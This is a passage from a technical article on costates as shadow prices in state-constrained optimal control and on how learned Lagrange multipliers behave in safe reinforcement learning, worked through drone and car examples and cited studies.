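where H(t) is the maximised Hamiltonian. A companion theorem puts p(t) in the generalized gradient in x alone, possibly for a different costate. Bettiol and Vinter announced both results in 2008, and the full paper is *Sensitivity Interpretations of the Costate Variable for Optimal Control Problems* (2010). Bettiol, Frankowska and Vinter later showed, in *Improved Sensitivity Relations in State Constrained Optimal Control* (2015), that one costate can satisfy both relations, under a weaker inward-pointing condition.

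The proof replaces the constraint with a penalty proportional to the largest violation along the path. It also allows small changes to the state's velocity, with a penalty based on the gradients of V at nearby points. The original path is still optimal in this larger problem, so no change in velocity can improve the objective by more than its penalty. The costate must therefore lie among those gradients.

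The relation holds for the true costate, not for the continuous pseudo-costate. Bettiol and Vinter note that both give the same information about optimal controls, but only the true costate is the multiplier on dx/dt = f. Frankowska's *Value Function in deterministic optimal control* (2018) reverses their notation, stating the 2015 theorem with q for the true costate and p for the pseudo-costate.

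A stronger conclusion holds when there is no state constraint and the dynamics and final reward are differentiable. From a slightly different state x + δ, the system can repeat its old control, which changes the reward by p·δ to first order. The best reward from x + δ can't be lower than that, so the costate never overstates the value of a small displacement. Frankowska notes that this one-sided relation, unlike the generalized-gradient relation, leads to sufficient conditions for optimality. With a state constraint, the costate can overstate the value. The waiting drone's costate predicts a gain of 0.1 from an extra 0.1 of height, but the actual gain is zero.

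### Several valid costates

A solver may return a costate other than the one in the theorem. Consider a balance that gains |y| per hour for one hour and then loses |y| per hour for the next, where y is a fixed number and the reward is the final balance. The two hours cancel, so V at the start doesn't depend on y. But |y| has a kink at y = 0, where the costate equation allows any slope between −1 and 1 at each moment. If the slope is 1 in the first hour and −1 in the second, each hour contributes 1 to the starting costate for y, which is then 2. This costate satisfies every condition of the maximum principle, but the true price is 0, because an actual change in y would change |y| equally in both hours. Bettiol and Vinter mention that such examples exist even without state constraints. A dynamics model made of rectified linear units, a common building block of neural networks, has similar kinks.

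A state constraint can produce the same ambiguity even when everything is smooth. Suppose the drone starts on the ground at t = 1. The measure can then have an extra atom of any weight a at that instant, which makes the starting costate 1 + a. The optimal control doesn't change, because the maximisation condition applies only at almost every t. Bettiol and Vinter's theorem includes a further condition involving the slope of V at the starting point, which only a = 0 satisfies.

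A state can have several costates when several optimal paths start from it. Let dx/dt = u with u between −1 and 1, and let the reward be |x(1)|. From x = 0, going left is as good as going right, and V = |x| + 1 − t has a kink there. The costate is 1 on the path to the right and −1 on the path to the left. In *Sensitivity relations for the Mayer problem with differential inclusions*, Cannarsa, Frankowska and Scarinci (2014) link each nonzero limiting gradient of V at such a point to its own family of optimal paths, and families for different gradients share no path.

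### States that no control can save

If no safe path starts from a state, V is −∞ there, and this can happen to a state that is itself safe. At t = 0 the ground under the drone is at −3 and rising at rate 4, faster than the drone can climb. A drone that starts at −2.8 is 0.2 above the ground. Climbing at full rate, it gets to −1.3 by t = 0.5, when the ground is already at −1.25. The lowest starting height that works is −2.75, from which the best reward is −3.75. For the car, an example is a gap of twelve metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² and the lorry keeps a steady speed, the driver needs 2.5 metres to match it and has only 2 before the limit. (Reachability analysis, a method for computing which states can still be kept safe, finds these boundaries.)

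A drone that starts at exactly −2.75 must climb at rate 3 until t = 0.5, when it grazes the ground. It can then follow the ground, with costate 1 until the summit. The measure may also have an atom of any weight a ≥ 0 at t = 0.5, which makes the costate 1 + a before that time. All these costates satisfy the maximum principle and the jump conditions. The costate with a = 0 correctly values extra height at the start, which is worth 1 per unit. No finite costate captures the effect of starting lower, because any loss of height makes a crash unavoidable.

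V can also jump between two finite values. In an example from *Optimal Switching in Finite Horizon under State Constraints* (2014), an operator earns a steady income and pays c for each switch between two modes. The constraint forces a switch unless a state variable is at least as large as the time remaining. V therefore drops by c when that variable falls below this threshold, which is well inside the permitted region. The slope of V is zero on both sides of the threshold, so a price based on the slope does not reflect the loss.

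### Abnormal multipliers

The drone that starts at −2.75 also has multipliers with ψ = 0, which remove the reward from the conditions. One such choice has an atom of weight 1 at t = 0.5, with p equal to 1 before it and 0 after it. This makes the Hamiltonian pu. Maximizing it requires u = 3 before t = 0.5 and allows any control afterwards, so a drone that then climbed needlessly high would also satisfy the conditions. Control theorists call such multipliers *abnormal*. They describe how to stay safe until t = 0.5 but contain no information about the penalty for climbing.

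If the motors in this flight could reach any rate below 3 but not 3 itself, no safe flight would exist, and the best reward would fall from −3.75 to −∞. In *Nondegenerate Abnormality, Controllability, and Gap Phenomena in Optimal Control with State Constraints*, Fusco and Motta (2021) call a path isolated if it satisfies the constraints only with idealised controls and every nearby path with real controls violates them. They prove that an isolated path always has abnormal multipliers. So if every valid set of multipliers for an idealised optimum has ψ > 0, real controls can get as close to its reward as desired.

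*Relationship between Maximum Principle and Dynamic Programming* (Bokanowski, Désilles and Zidani, 2021) derives sensitivity relations for constraints that apply at a finite number of set times, and these relations also cover abnormal multipliers. The paper uses an auxiliary value function that depends on a target reward as well as the state. Each path is scored by its shortfall from the target or its worst constraint violation, whichever is larger, and the function's value is the lowest score over all paths. In the sensitivity relations, ψ measures the effect of changing the target. When ψ = 0, accepting less reward does not reduce the violation.

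### The inward-pointing condition

At the ground, h rises at rate 2(2 − t) − u. Full climb makes this rate negative only after t = 0.5, so the inward-pointing condition fails until then. Raising the maximum climb rate from 3 to 5 would make the condition hold throughout. Every starting height above the ground would then be survivable, and V would equal −(1 − x) up to height 1.

The condition makes V finite because a path can always turn back at the limit. It also bounds V's slope. According to Caillau and colleagues, when it holds, any path that violates the constraint by at most δ has a safe path within a fixed multiple of δ. At t = 1 the drone's maximum climb rate exceeds the ground's by 1, so a drone that is 0.01 too low needs about 0.01 units of time to recover. Small displacements therefore cause proportionally small changes in reward. Without the condition, V may be discontinuous.

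We can also see how it limits abnormal multipliers. With ψ = 0, the drone's costate p at time t is the weight of μ remaining at that time. While any weight remains, p is positive and the drone must climb at rate 3. After t = 0.5 the ground rises more slowly, so a drone climbing at rate 3 could reach it only from below. Therefore μ can have no weight at later times. This argument doesn't exclude an atom of μ at the starting instant, which is possible when the flight begins on the ground. Excluding that atom takes further inward-pointing conditions, as Becerril and Cortez (2026) explain in *Nondegeneracy Conditions for Control Problems with Nonregular Mixed Constraints*.

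*Rotational controls and uniqueness of constrained viscosity solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi PDE* (2021) traces the condition to Petrov's work on minimum-time problems and Soner's on state constraints. It explains that V must be continuous for the HJB equation to have V as its only solution in the appropriate generalized sense. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) also assumes the condition in analyzing policy iteration, a computational method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Under this assumption, the region near the limit can be divided into a finite number of patches, each with one fixed control that points inward throughout the patch.

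Many real systems don't satisfy the inward-pointing condition. When a constraint has order two or higher, as the car's does, the control has no direct effect on dh/dt, so Bettiol and Vinter's theorem doesn't apply. The costate may still be the right price, but showing this requires a separate argument. *Rotational controls and uniqueness* uses a weaker, higher-order condition that works for some systems. *SIR Epidemics With State-Dependent Costs and ICU Constraints* (2021) models an epidemic with limited intensive-care capacity. In that model, only part of the boundary satisfies the inward-pointing condition, and the standard results on V don't apply directly.

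### Reading a price

If a costate from a solver or a critic is finite, and the conditions above hold, it gives the value of a small displacement in at least one direction. It doesn't measure how close the system is to unavoidable failure. A drone that starts at −2.74 has a costate of 1, the same as one that starts at 0, but it can't avoid failure if it loses another 0.02 of height. A safety engineer has to compute that margin separately.

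An infinite price means that no reward makes up for the change, so adjusting the reward weights won't help. The system needs more control authority, a looser limit or a different starting state. The way the constraint is written is worth checking before changing the hardware, because squaring the overshoot makes the price of even a harmless limit infinite. An infinite price may also be hard to spot, since a solver could report that the problem is infeasible, its multiplier could keep growing, or, at the edge of the survivable set, it could return one of the finite values 1 + a.

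If the price is not unique, the one the solver returns may be wrong for changes in both directions. For the drone at −2.75, a solution with a = 5 predicts that lowering the ground by 0.1 everywhere will raise the reward by 0.6, but the real gain is 0.1. Raising the ground by 0.1 leaves no safe flight. The most reliable check is to solve the problem twice more, with the limit or the state moved slightly each way. If the two rates differ, the engineer should design for the rate in the direction where errors are dangerous.

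## Safety constraints with a single learned multiplier

Safe reinforcement learning usually learns a single scalar multiplier λ for the whole task, rather than a costate or a constraint measure that varies over time.

For constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) with a fixed number of steps, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as

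maximise J(π) = E[Σr] subject to C(π) = E[Σc] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and the safety cost at each step, π is the policy and d is the budget. Tasks without a fixed end use discounted sums. Let F(d) be the best return within the budget d. Ideally λ equals the shadow price F′(d).

### Dual ascent

The Lagrangian is J(π) − λ(C(π) − d). For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the best policy solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. Much of the method's popularity comes from this, because any existing algorithm can do the work. *Dual ascent* then adjusts λ between policy updates:

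1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Fit two critics, one to the return and one to the safety cost.
3. Estimate each action's advantage for reward, A_r, and for cost, A_c, and shift the policy towards actions with a high A_r − λA_c.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the average cost of an episode in the batch and η is a step size.
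5. Go back to step 1.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library, gives typical settings of d = 25, η = 0.035 and a starting λ of 0.001. At these settings, a batch that averages 50 would raise λ by 0.875 in step 4. The library also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, which leaves the best policy unchanged and keeps a large λ from causing very large policy updates. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, from a similar library, warns that the results depend heavily on the starting λ and on η. If either is too large, the reward may be low; otherwise, the policy may violate the constraint.

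Suppose a policy maximises J − λC exactly and has cost c₀. No policy with cost c₀ or less can have a higher return, since it would also have a higher J − λC. The policy is therefore optimal for a budget of c₀, and λ is a valid price at that budget, whatever the original budget d was. This will matter later for methods that leave part of the budget unused.

### The accumulated cost as a state

In continuous time, λ is a costate. Add a state y that accumulates the safety cost, with dy/dt = c(x, u, t) and y(0) = 0, and require y(T) ≤ d at the end. With q for the costate of y, the Hamiltonian is

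H = r + p·f + qc

The Hamiltonian H does not depend on the accumulated cost y, so the costate q of y satisfies dq/dt = −H_y = 0 and is constant. Subtracting λ(y(T) − d) from the reward gives the terminal condition q(T) = −λ. So q = −λ at every point in the task, which means that each unit of cost already incurred lowers the best obtainable penalized reward by λ.

The costate of x now satisfies dp/dt = −r_x − p·f_x + λc_x. If the cost is a function of the constraint, c = φ(h), then c_x = φ′(h)h_x, and the last term has the same form as the constraint measure's term in the maximum principle, with the density λφ′(h) in place of μ. Together, λ and the cost signal therefore imply a constraint measure. The designer's choice of φ determines how that measure distributes its weight over time, and λ only scales it.

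When a task involves chance, q is the same on every run, because expected cost is linear in y. For the car with a budget of two seconds, the twenty-first second spent too close on a bad trip is penalized as much as the first. If the budget had to hold on every trip, the price of the next second would depend on how many were left, and the policy would need to observe y. *Saute RL* (2022) gives the policy such a state. In its Car Goal task, a plain Lagrangian method had an average safety cost of 16.65 during training, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 51 or more. With the added state, the average was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero, while the task score fell only from 2.91 to 2.81.

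### Three ways to charge the drone

Suppose the drone levels off at height 1 − δ, a distance δ below the summit of the hill. The climb costs 1 − δ regardless of its timing, so the drone can reach that height before the ground does at no extra cost. It is then below the ground while (t − 2)² < δ, which lasts 2√δ. Three natural cost signals penalize this violation differently.

**The largest violation** is δ, so the penalised reward is −(1 − δ) − λδ = −1 + (1 − λ)δ. For any λ above 1 the best choice is δ = 0, and for any λ below 1 the drone never climbs. A penalty that enforces a limit with a finite weight, like the unsquared overshoot in the static problem, is called an *exact penalty*. With a budget of d the drone can stop d short, so F(d) = −1 + d and the price is 1. This price equals the total weight of μ, because allowing a violation of d everywhere is the same as lowering the ground by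 d everywhere.

This signal is a maximum, not a sum over steps, so it doesn't fit a CMDP directly. The program can make it fit by storing the deepest violation so far as an extra state variable and adding each increase to the constraint total as it happens.

**The violation integrated over time.** The area between the ground and the drone is (4/3)δ^(3/2), and the penalised reward is

−(1 − δ) − (4/3)λδ^(3/2)

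The Lagrangian's slope in δ, the drone's shortfall from the summit, is 1 − 2λ√δ. For any λ of at least ½, this slope is zero at δ = 1/(4λ²), so the drone always falls short, by 0.01 at λ = 5 and by 0.0001 at λ = 50. With a budget of d, the shortfall is (3d/4)^(2/3) and the shadow price is ½(3d/4)^(−1/3), which goes to infinity as d goes to zero.

The costate gives the same value of δ. Here φ′(h) is 1 below the ground and 0 above it, so p must fall from 1 to 0 at rate λ while the drone is below the ground. This takes time 1/λ, and setting the time below ground, 2√δ, equal to 1/λ gives δ = 1/(4λ²). The implied measure spreads a weight of 1 evenly over an interval of length 1/λ centred on t = 2. As λ diverges, this measure approaches the atom at the summit, while λ times the time below ground, which is the shadow price of raising the ground everywhere, stays at 1.

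With d = 0 the shadow price is infinite and the cost is always positive, so dual ascent raises λ at every update. If the drone responds optimally each time, each update adds η/(6λ³), and λ after k updates is about (2ηk/3)^(1/4). With η = 0.035, λ is 2.2 after a thousand updates and only 2.6 after two thousand, when the drone still flies 0.04 into the hill even though λ appears to have converged.

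Many safety benchmarks in effect use **the time spent in violation** as their signal, because they add a penalty of 1 for every unsafe step. The penalised reward is −(1 − δ) − 2λ√δ. Writing s = √δ turns it into −1 + s² − 2λs, which curves upwards in s, so its maximum is at one end of the range. Full safety (s = 0) gives −1, and never climbing (s = 1) gives −2λ. These are equal at the threshold weight, λ = ½. A shallow dip is penalised relatively heavily, because a shortfall of 0.01 already puts the drone below ground for 0.2 units of time, but the penalty per second does not increase with depth.

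For an intermediate budget such as d = 1, a drone that must fly the same way every time can at best earn a reward of −0.75, by stopping ¼ short of the summit. It does better by tossing a coin before take-off. On heads it flies safely, with reward −1 and no time below ground, and on tails it stays at height 0, with reward 0 and two units of time below ground. The average time below ground is 1, which is within the budget, and the average reward is −0.5. In general, randomising gives an average reward of −1 + d/2, compared with −1 + d²/4 for the best single flight.

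| Cost signal | Best reward, F(d) | Price, F′(d) | Price as d goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest violation | −1 + d | 1 | 1 |
| Violation integrated over time | −1 + (3d/4)^(2/3) | ½(3d/4)^(−1/3) | Infinite |
| Time in violation, with randomising | −1 + d/2 | ½ | ½ |

All three signals describe the same set of safe flights when the budget is zero, but their shadow prices are 1, infinity and ½. A learned λ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which cost signal produced it. Because Slater's condition fails at a zero budget, every weight above the threshold is also a valid multiplier for the first and third signals.

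### Randomised policies and the duality gap

With time in violation as the cost, no fixed λ produces the coin toss. At λ = 0.49 the drone never climbs, at 0.51 it flies safely, and at exactly 0.5 the two flights tie. Dual ascent alternates between the two flights instead. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.2 and d = 1, λ rises to 0.6, where the drone flies safely, and then keeps alternating between 0.4 and 0.6. Over many updates, the average cost is 1, the average reward is −0.5 and the average λ is 0.5, all of which are correct. But the policy that remains when training stops either always flies safely or always flies straight into the hill.

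The shape of F determines whether multipliers can solve a CMDP. A duality gap arises when F curves upwards, as it does for single flights of the drone. At d = 1, the best bound from any multiplier is −0.5, which is 0.25 more than a single flight can earn. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap vanishes when all randomised policies are available, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

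The proof describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The expected return and expected cost are both linear in this measure, and the set of measures that policies can produce is convex. So if one policy is best for a budget d₁ and another for d₂, some policy has the average of their returns and of their costs. F therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which makes it concave. With Slater's condition, concavity is enough for the best multiplier bound to equal F(d). In the drone's case, the mixed policy can randomise just its first step, because the drone's height then shows which flight it is on.

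*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that this theorem appears to make a constrained problem no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multiplier. But in the drone example, even the exact multiplier doesn't determine the right policy, because at λ = 0.5 an optimiser may return either flight. The theorem also concerns average cost, so a policy that crashes into the hill on half its flights fully satisfies the constraint. A zero duality gap therefore doesn't ensure safety when the constraint is hard.

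A neural network can't represent every policy, and Paternain and colleagues bound what this costs. Suppose that for every policy some setting of the network has action probabilities that differ from it by at most ε in total at any state. Then with one constraint, the dual value for network policies is lower than the true best return by at most

(B₀ + λ_ε·B)·ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the cost per step, γ is the discount factor, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a budget tightened by Bε/(1 − γ). The first term is the return lost by imitating a policy imperfectly. The second pays for a safety margin: the network imitates the best policy for the tighter budget, so that its errors don't break the original one, and λ_ε is the price of that tightening. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, both bounds equal to 1 and λ_ε = 1, the loss is at most 2 on a return that can't exceed 100. If λ_ε were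 50, the loss could be 51, and if no policy met the tighter budget, λ_ε would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

The experiment uses a grid world where a short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, and the program has to avoid the bridge with 99% probability. When the policy step used an exact shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. With one policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. The gap widened when neighbouring squares were merged so that the policy could distinguish fewer positions, and with very coarse merging the program never learned the task.

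Paternain and colleagues also caution that most networks people use are not universal approximators in this sense, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't choose between climb rates of 0 and 3 with equal probability while avoiding the rates in between. It could still imitate this random choice by making the rest of the flight depend on a small random climb at the start, but it would have to learn to do so during training.

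Their convergence theorem limits the number of dual updates to |λ₀ − λ*|²/(2ηε′), where λ₀ is the starting multiplier, λ* the optimal one and ε′ the desired accuracy. After those updates, some error remains from the step size, the network and the imperfect policy optimisation. The guarantee covers the dual value, which can be accurate even when λ is not. For example, if the cost is the drone's largest violation and d = 0.01, the dual value for λ ≥ 1 is −1 + 0.01λ. A multiplier of 2 is twice the true price but raises the dual value by only 0.01.

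### How λ behaves in training

In practice λ often oscillates. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to step 4, which adds up past violations and is what control engineers call *integral control*. The drone reproduces the effect. Let the cost be its largest violation, 1 − H, where H is the height at which it levels off, and let gradient steps adjust H. With training time s treated as continuous and α as the multiplier's learning rate,

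dH/ds = λ − 1 and dλ/ds = α(1 − H − d)

Together these give d²H/ds² = −α(H − (1 − d)), the equation of a frictionless spring. H oscillates indefinitely around the correct height 1 − d, and λ around the correct shadow price of 1, a quarter of a cycle out of step. Stooke and colleagues show the same quarter-cycle shift between cost and multiplier in a simulated robot task. In the drone's case, λ averages exactly 1 over a full cycle, but a single reading may differ from the correct price.

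Their remedy was a PID controller, which sets λ from the current violation (proportional), the accumulated violation (integral) and the rate at which the cost is changing (derivative). The proportional term adds −β·dH/ds to the spring equation. This term acts as friction, so the oscillations die out. Once training settles, the violation and its rate of change are both zero, and only the integral term is left. The proportional and derivative terms therefore affect how λ reaches its final value but not the value itself.

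Later evidence for PID is mixed. In the *Saute RL* experiments, it did no better than a plain Lagrangian method even after considerable tuning. On Car Goal it lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues studied λ in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For an expanded 2026 version, they trained PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on eight simulated navigation and running tasks. For each task they fixed λ at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs of 35 million steps per value, and took λ* to be the value at which the cost curve crosses the budget. For a budget of 25, λ* ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across the tasks. On all eight tasks, λ* was higher for tighter budgets, as a price should be when F is concave. On Push, a navigation task, it rose from 0.73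 to 2.24 when the budget fell from 25 to 10.

Two results from Spoor and colleagues don't fit the exact theory, in which a policy depends only on the λ it is optimal for. In the original four-task version, λ updated by dual ascent matched the return of the fixed λ* on two tasks and exceeded it on the other two. They attribute this to very different learning trajectories. If so, a trained policy depends on the whole history of λ, not just its last value.

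The other result comes from the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to run under a speed limit. Return rises steeply with allowed cost up to about 25, then slowly up to about 300, then steeply again. This curve isn't concave, so by Paternain and colleagues' theorem the trained policies in the middle can't be the best available. Choosing at random between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one before each run would beat them. Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner among fixed, dual-ascent and PID multipliers, though they tried only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off.

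Two methods from 2026 change the update more radically. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates λ using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It models the expected cost as a dynamical system with λ as its input, and treats all unknown effects, such as noise and changes in the policy, as one disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs so that λ can cancel it. The PID update is a special case of this method. The method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d.

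Across four learning algorithms and two driving tasks, ADRC always had the lowest violation rate, which is the share of training spent over budget. With PPO on the Racecar Goal task, the rate was 81% for dual ascent, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. The advantage was sometimes small. With TD3 instead of PPO on the same task, the rates were 75%, 73% and 71%. Much of the benefit seems to come from the moving target, since removing it in a separate PPO test raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. While the target is moving, λ acts partly as a control signal, so it could be a shadow price only after the cost has settled.

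*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* drops the incremental update. After each batch it computes λ afresh by minimising a smooth function of the recorded runs. When λ lies strictly between zero and its cap, it satisfies

λ = β(c̄ + m(λ) − d)

where c̄ is the average cost, β is a constant, and m(λ) is another average of the cost that gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return. With β = 0.1, d = 25 and both averages equal to 20, λ is 1.5, so the method penalises cost even though the policy is within budget. On a four-legged running task, Ant, the share of training updates over budget fell from 38.7% under dual ascent to 6.7%, with almost no loss of reward (3,200 compared with 3,206). On Walker2d, a two-legged one, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%.

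This control makes λ less reliable as a shadow price. If the average cost settles exactly at d, the formula gives λ = β·m(λ), which depends on β, a constant the engineer picks. The paper proves that λ equals the true multiplier λ* when β is λ*/m(λ*), but choosing that β requires knowing λ*. In practice, the method tends to keep the cost below the budget. In one task from HASARD, a benchmark based on first-person images, the cost was 12.8 against a budget of 50. If that policy is a best response to its λ, then λ is the shadow price for a budget of 12.8, and the shadow price at 50 could be much lower.

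### Testing a learned price

One can test directly whether λ is a price by training at a budget d, averaging λ over the last part of training, then retraining at slightly different budgets and comparing λ with the change in return per unit of cost. For the drone with violation integrated over time and d = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.186. Moving the budget to 0.08 and 0.12 gives a slope of 1.19, close to the multiplier. With time in violation as the cost and a budget of 0.5, λ hovers around 0.5, but the best single flight gains only 0.25 per unit of budget. The test would reveal this mismatch, which arises because λ is the price when the drone can choose between flights at random, which the deployed drone doesn't do.

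Several details of real training need attention first. The slope should use the cost that each policy actually incurs, since it may differ from the budget. In Spoor and colleagues' study, the fixed λ* on the Circle task produced a cost of 4.75 against a budget of 25. Some methods also rescale the cost term by the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, as theirs does, and λ has to be converted back before it has units of return per unit of cost. A further mismatch comes from discounting. SafePO updates λ from the total cost of an episode, whereas policies usually learn from discounted advantages, with a factor of 0.99 per step in Spoor and colleagues' experiments. The policy then largely ignores costs more than a few hundred steps away, and λ may settle away from the slope even if everything converges. (Changing the length of a time step changes the units as well.)

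It is unclear whether anyone has published this test. Spoor and colleagues come close, because they plot return against cost and use the slope of the curve to describe how restrictive a budget is, but they don't compare the slope with λ. Their results also show how noisy the comparison would be. They trained three kinds of multiplier on Walker2d at budgets of 25 and 400. Dividing the difference in return between the two budgets by the difference in cost gives 4.1, 0.8 and 2.5, although all three estimate the same slope.

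The slope estimate gets noisier when the budgets are closer together. On Walker2d at a budget of 25, returns had a standard deviation of up to about 80 between runs. With a standard deviation of 80, ten runs each at budgets of 20 and 30 would give the slope a standard error of 3.6, and reducing that to 0.5 would take about 500 runs at each budget.

A check that takes less computation uses budgets that are far apart. Because F is concave, the average slope between two budgets must lie between their two prices. For the drone with integrated violation, the prices at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 are 1.19 and 0.94, and the average slope between them is 1.04. If the measured slope lies outside the range between two learned multipliers, converted to the right units, by more than noise can explain, at least one of the multipliers is not a price.

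## Networks that give every state its own multiplier

A limit on expected cost averages over starting states, so a policy can meet it by being very safe when it starts in some states and unsafe when it starts in others. A *statewise* constraint instead requires the policy to be safe from every possible starting state, and each state's requirement has its own shadow price.

Suppose the drone may start at any height x, and the reward is −½∫u² dt. From any height between −2.75 and 1, its best flight is a straight climb to the hillside, which it then follows to the summit. If the ground drops slightly everywhere, the best reward rises at the rate

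λ(x) = 4 − 2√(3 + x)

This price is 0.536 from height 0 and 2 from height −2. It is zero above height 1, and no safe flight exists from below −2.75. A single multiplier of 2 on the largest violation would keep the flights from 0 and −2 safe, but it would be the correct price only for the flight from −2. With a single multiplier of 1, the flight from −2 would go 1.25 below the ground. A continuous range of starting states has infinitely many prices, so programs approximate them with a *multiplier network*, λ(x).

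### Feasible actor-critic

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained such a network alongside a policy and its critics. Their Lagrangian, with the sign turned to maximise reward, is

E[V(x) − λ(x)(C(x) − d)]

where V(x) and C(x) are the return and the expected discounted cost from x under the current policy, and the average runs over starting states. Policy updates raise this quantity, while the multiplier network applies dual ascent at each starting state.

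Averaging over starting states gives common ones more weight in both the reward and the constraint. These weights cancel in λ(x), so λ(x) is the shadow price for a task that starts at x, regardless of how often tasks start there. Without the weight on the constraint, a start that is twice as common would have twice the multiplier. If a state never occurs as a start, any value of λ(x) is valid there, and the network's output comes only from generalisation. In practice, the program draws states from a buffer of past experience, so every visited state counts as a start.

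On two simulated navigation tasks, Ma and colleagues limited unsafe steps to 10% and then tested each policy for 100 episodes. The multiplier network's policy broke the limit in 3 episodes on one task and 8 on the other, compared with 47 to 77 for three methods that constrain only the average. It also had the lowest return on both tasks.

We should expect a lower return when the limit applies from each state than when it applies only on average. Every policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average, so the average constraint leaves at least as many policies to choose from. One of the paper's theorems states the opposite, but its proof relies on the false assumption that minimising a jointly convex function over one argument gives a concave function of the other, when the result is convex.

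### Multipliers that can only rise

With the usual cost of 1 for each unsafe step and 0 for each safe one, the expected cost from a state is never negative, so under a limit of zero each dual update either raises the multiplier or leaves it unchanged. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this for a scalar multiplier, and the same argument applies at every state. If a policy crashes often early in training, its multipliers grow large, and later safe behaviour can't reduce them. Large multipliers also produce large policy gradients wherever a violation remains, which *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) identifies as a cause of unstable training.

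A small tolerance lets the multiplier fall again. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this on the navigation task CarGoal1 with a budget of zero. Adding a tolerance of 0.0001 raised the return from 13.3 to 28.4, but it also made the policy less safe, raising the cost from 0.8 to 1.8.

Some methods allow slack but cap how much of it counts. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiplier that depends on the action as well as the state, and counts slack only up to a small positive constant to stop the multiplier from growing without limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a driving cost that cannot fall below −0.1, so that the policy gains nothing from extreme caution. Offsetting one violation of size 1 therefore takes at least ten safe steps.

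Another remedy is to constrain a quantity that is negative when the system is safe. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a safety index that combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach. The constraint requires the index to fall when it is positive and to stay at or below zero otherwise. A program can therefore detect a dangerous action before any collision, whereas a 0/1 cost stays at zero until one occurs. In four navigation settings, the trained policies had no violations, while methods using a 0/1 cost and a zero limit still had some. Because this constraint limits how the index changes, its multiplier resembles the indirect multiplier ν more than it resembles the constraint measure.

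Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the worst future value of h itself:

F(x) = the largest h(x(t)) from now on, starting from x

If a drone that starts at height 0 clears the summit by 0.1, then F = −0.1 and its multiplier can fall. But F includes the present moment, so it can't be negative for a drone already on the ground. The multiplier there can again only rise, and every value at or above the price is valid.

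For states that no policy can keep safe, F is always positive and λ(x) grows without limit. Yu and colleagues therefore cap it at a large λ_max. They show that as the cap grows, the solution approaches a policy that maximises return from the states it can keep safe and minimises the worst violation from the others. They prove convergence to a local optimum, assuming that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the multiplier learns more slowly than the policy and the policy more slowly than the critics. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover the continuous states used in their experiments.

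In one test, the safe region learned for a simple point mass closely matched a numerical solution. In another, a simulated quadrotor had to track a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitudes, and the trained policy kept it within them. These results support the learned F, but they don't test whether λ(x) is a price.

### ALaM step by step

Ma and colleagues had reported that their multiplier network was prone to oscillation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to fix this with a method they call ALaM. It has five parts:

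1. **Feasibility function.** Choose a function F(x) that is at most zero exactly when the policy stays safe forever from x. The experiments use the discounted number of unsafe steps, with a discount factor of 0.99.
2. **Slack variable.** Replace F(x) ≤ 0 with F(x) + s(x) = 0, where s(x) ≥ 0.
3. **Quadratic penalty.** Subtract the average of λ(F + s) + (ρ/2)(F + s)² from the return, where ρ is a penalty factor. The best slack is max(−λ/ρ − F, 0), which makes F + s equal to max(F, −λ/ρ). The program can therefore optimise the policy without computing s.
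4. **Regression target.** Train the multiplier network to match max(λ + ρF, 0). At the new policy, this is the effective price that the multiplier and the quadratic penalty together put on F. Using it as the next λ makes that policy satisfy the stationarity condition of the ordinary Lagrangian.
5. **Penalty schedule.** Compute the root-mean-square of F + s. If it exceeds 1/ρ, multiply ρ by 1.01, up to a maximum of 5.

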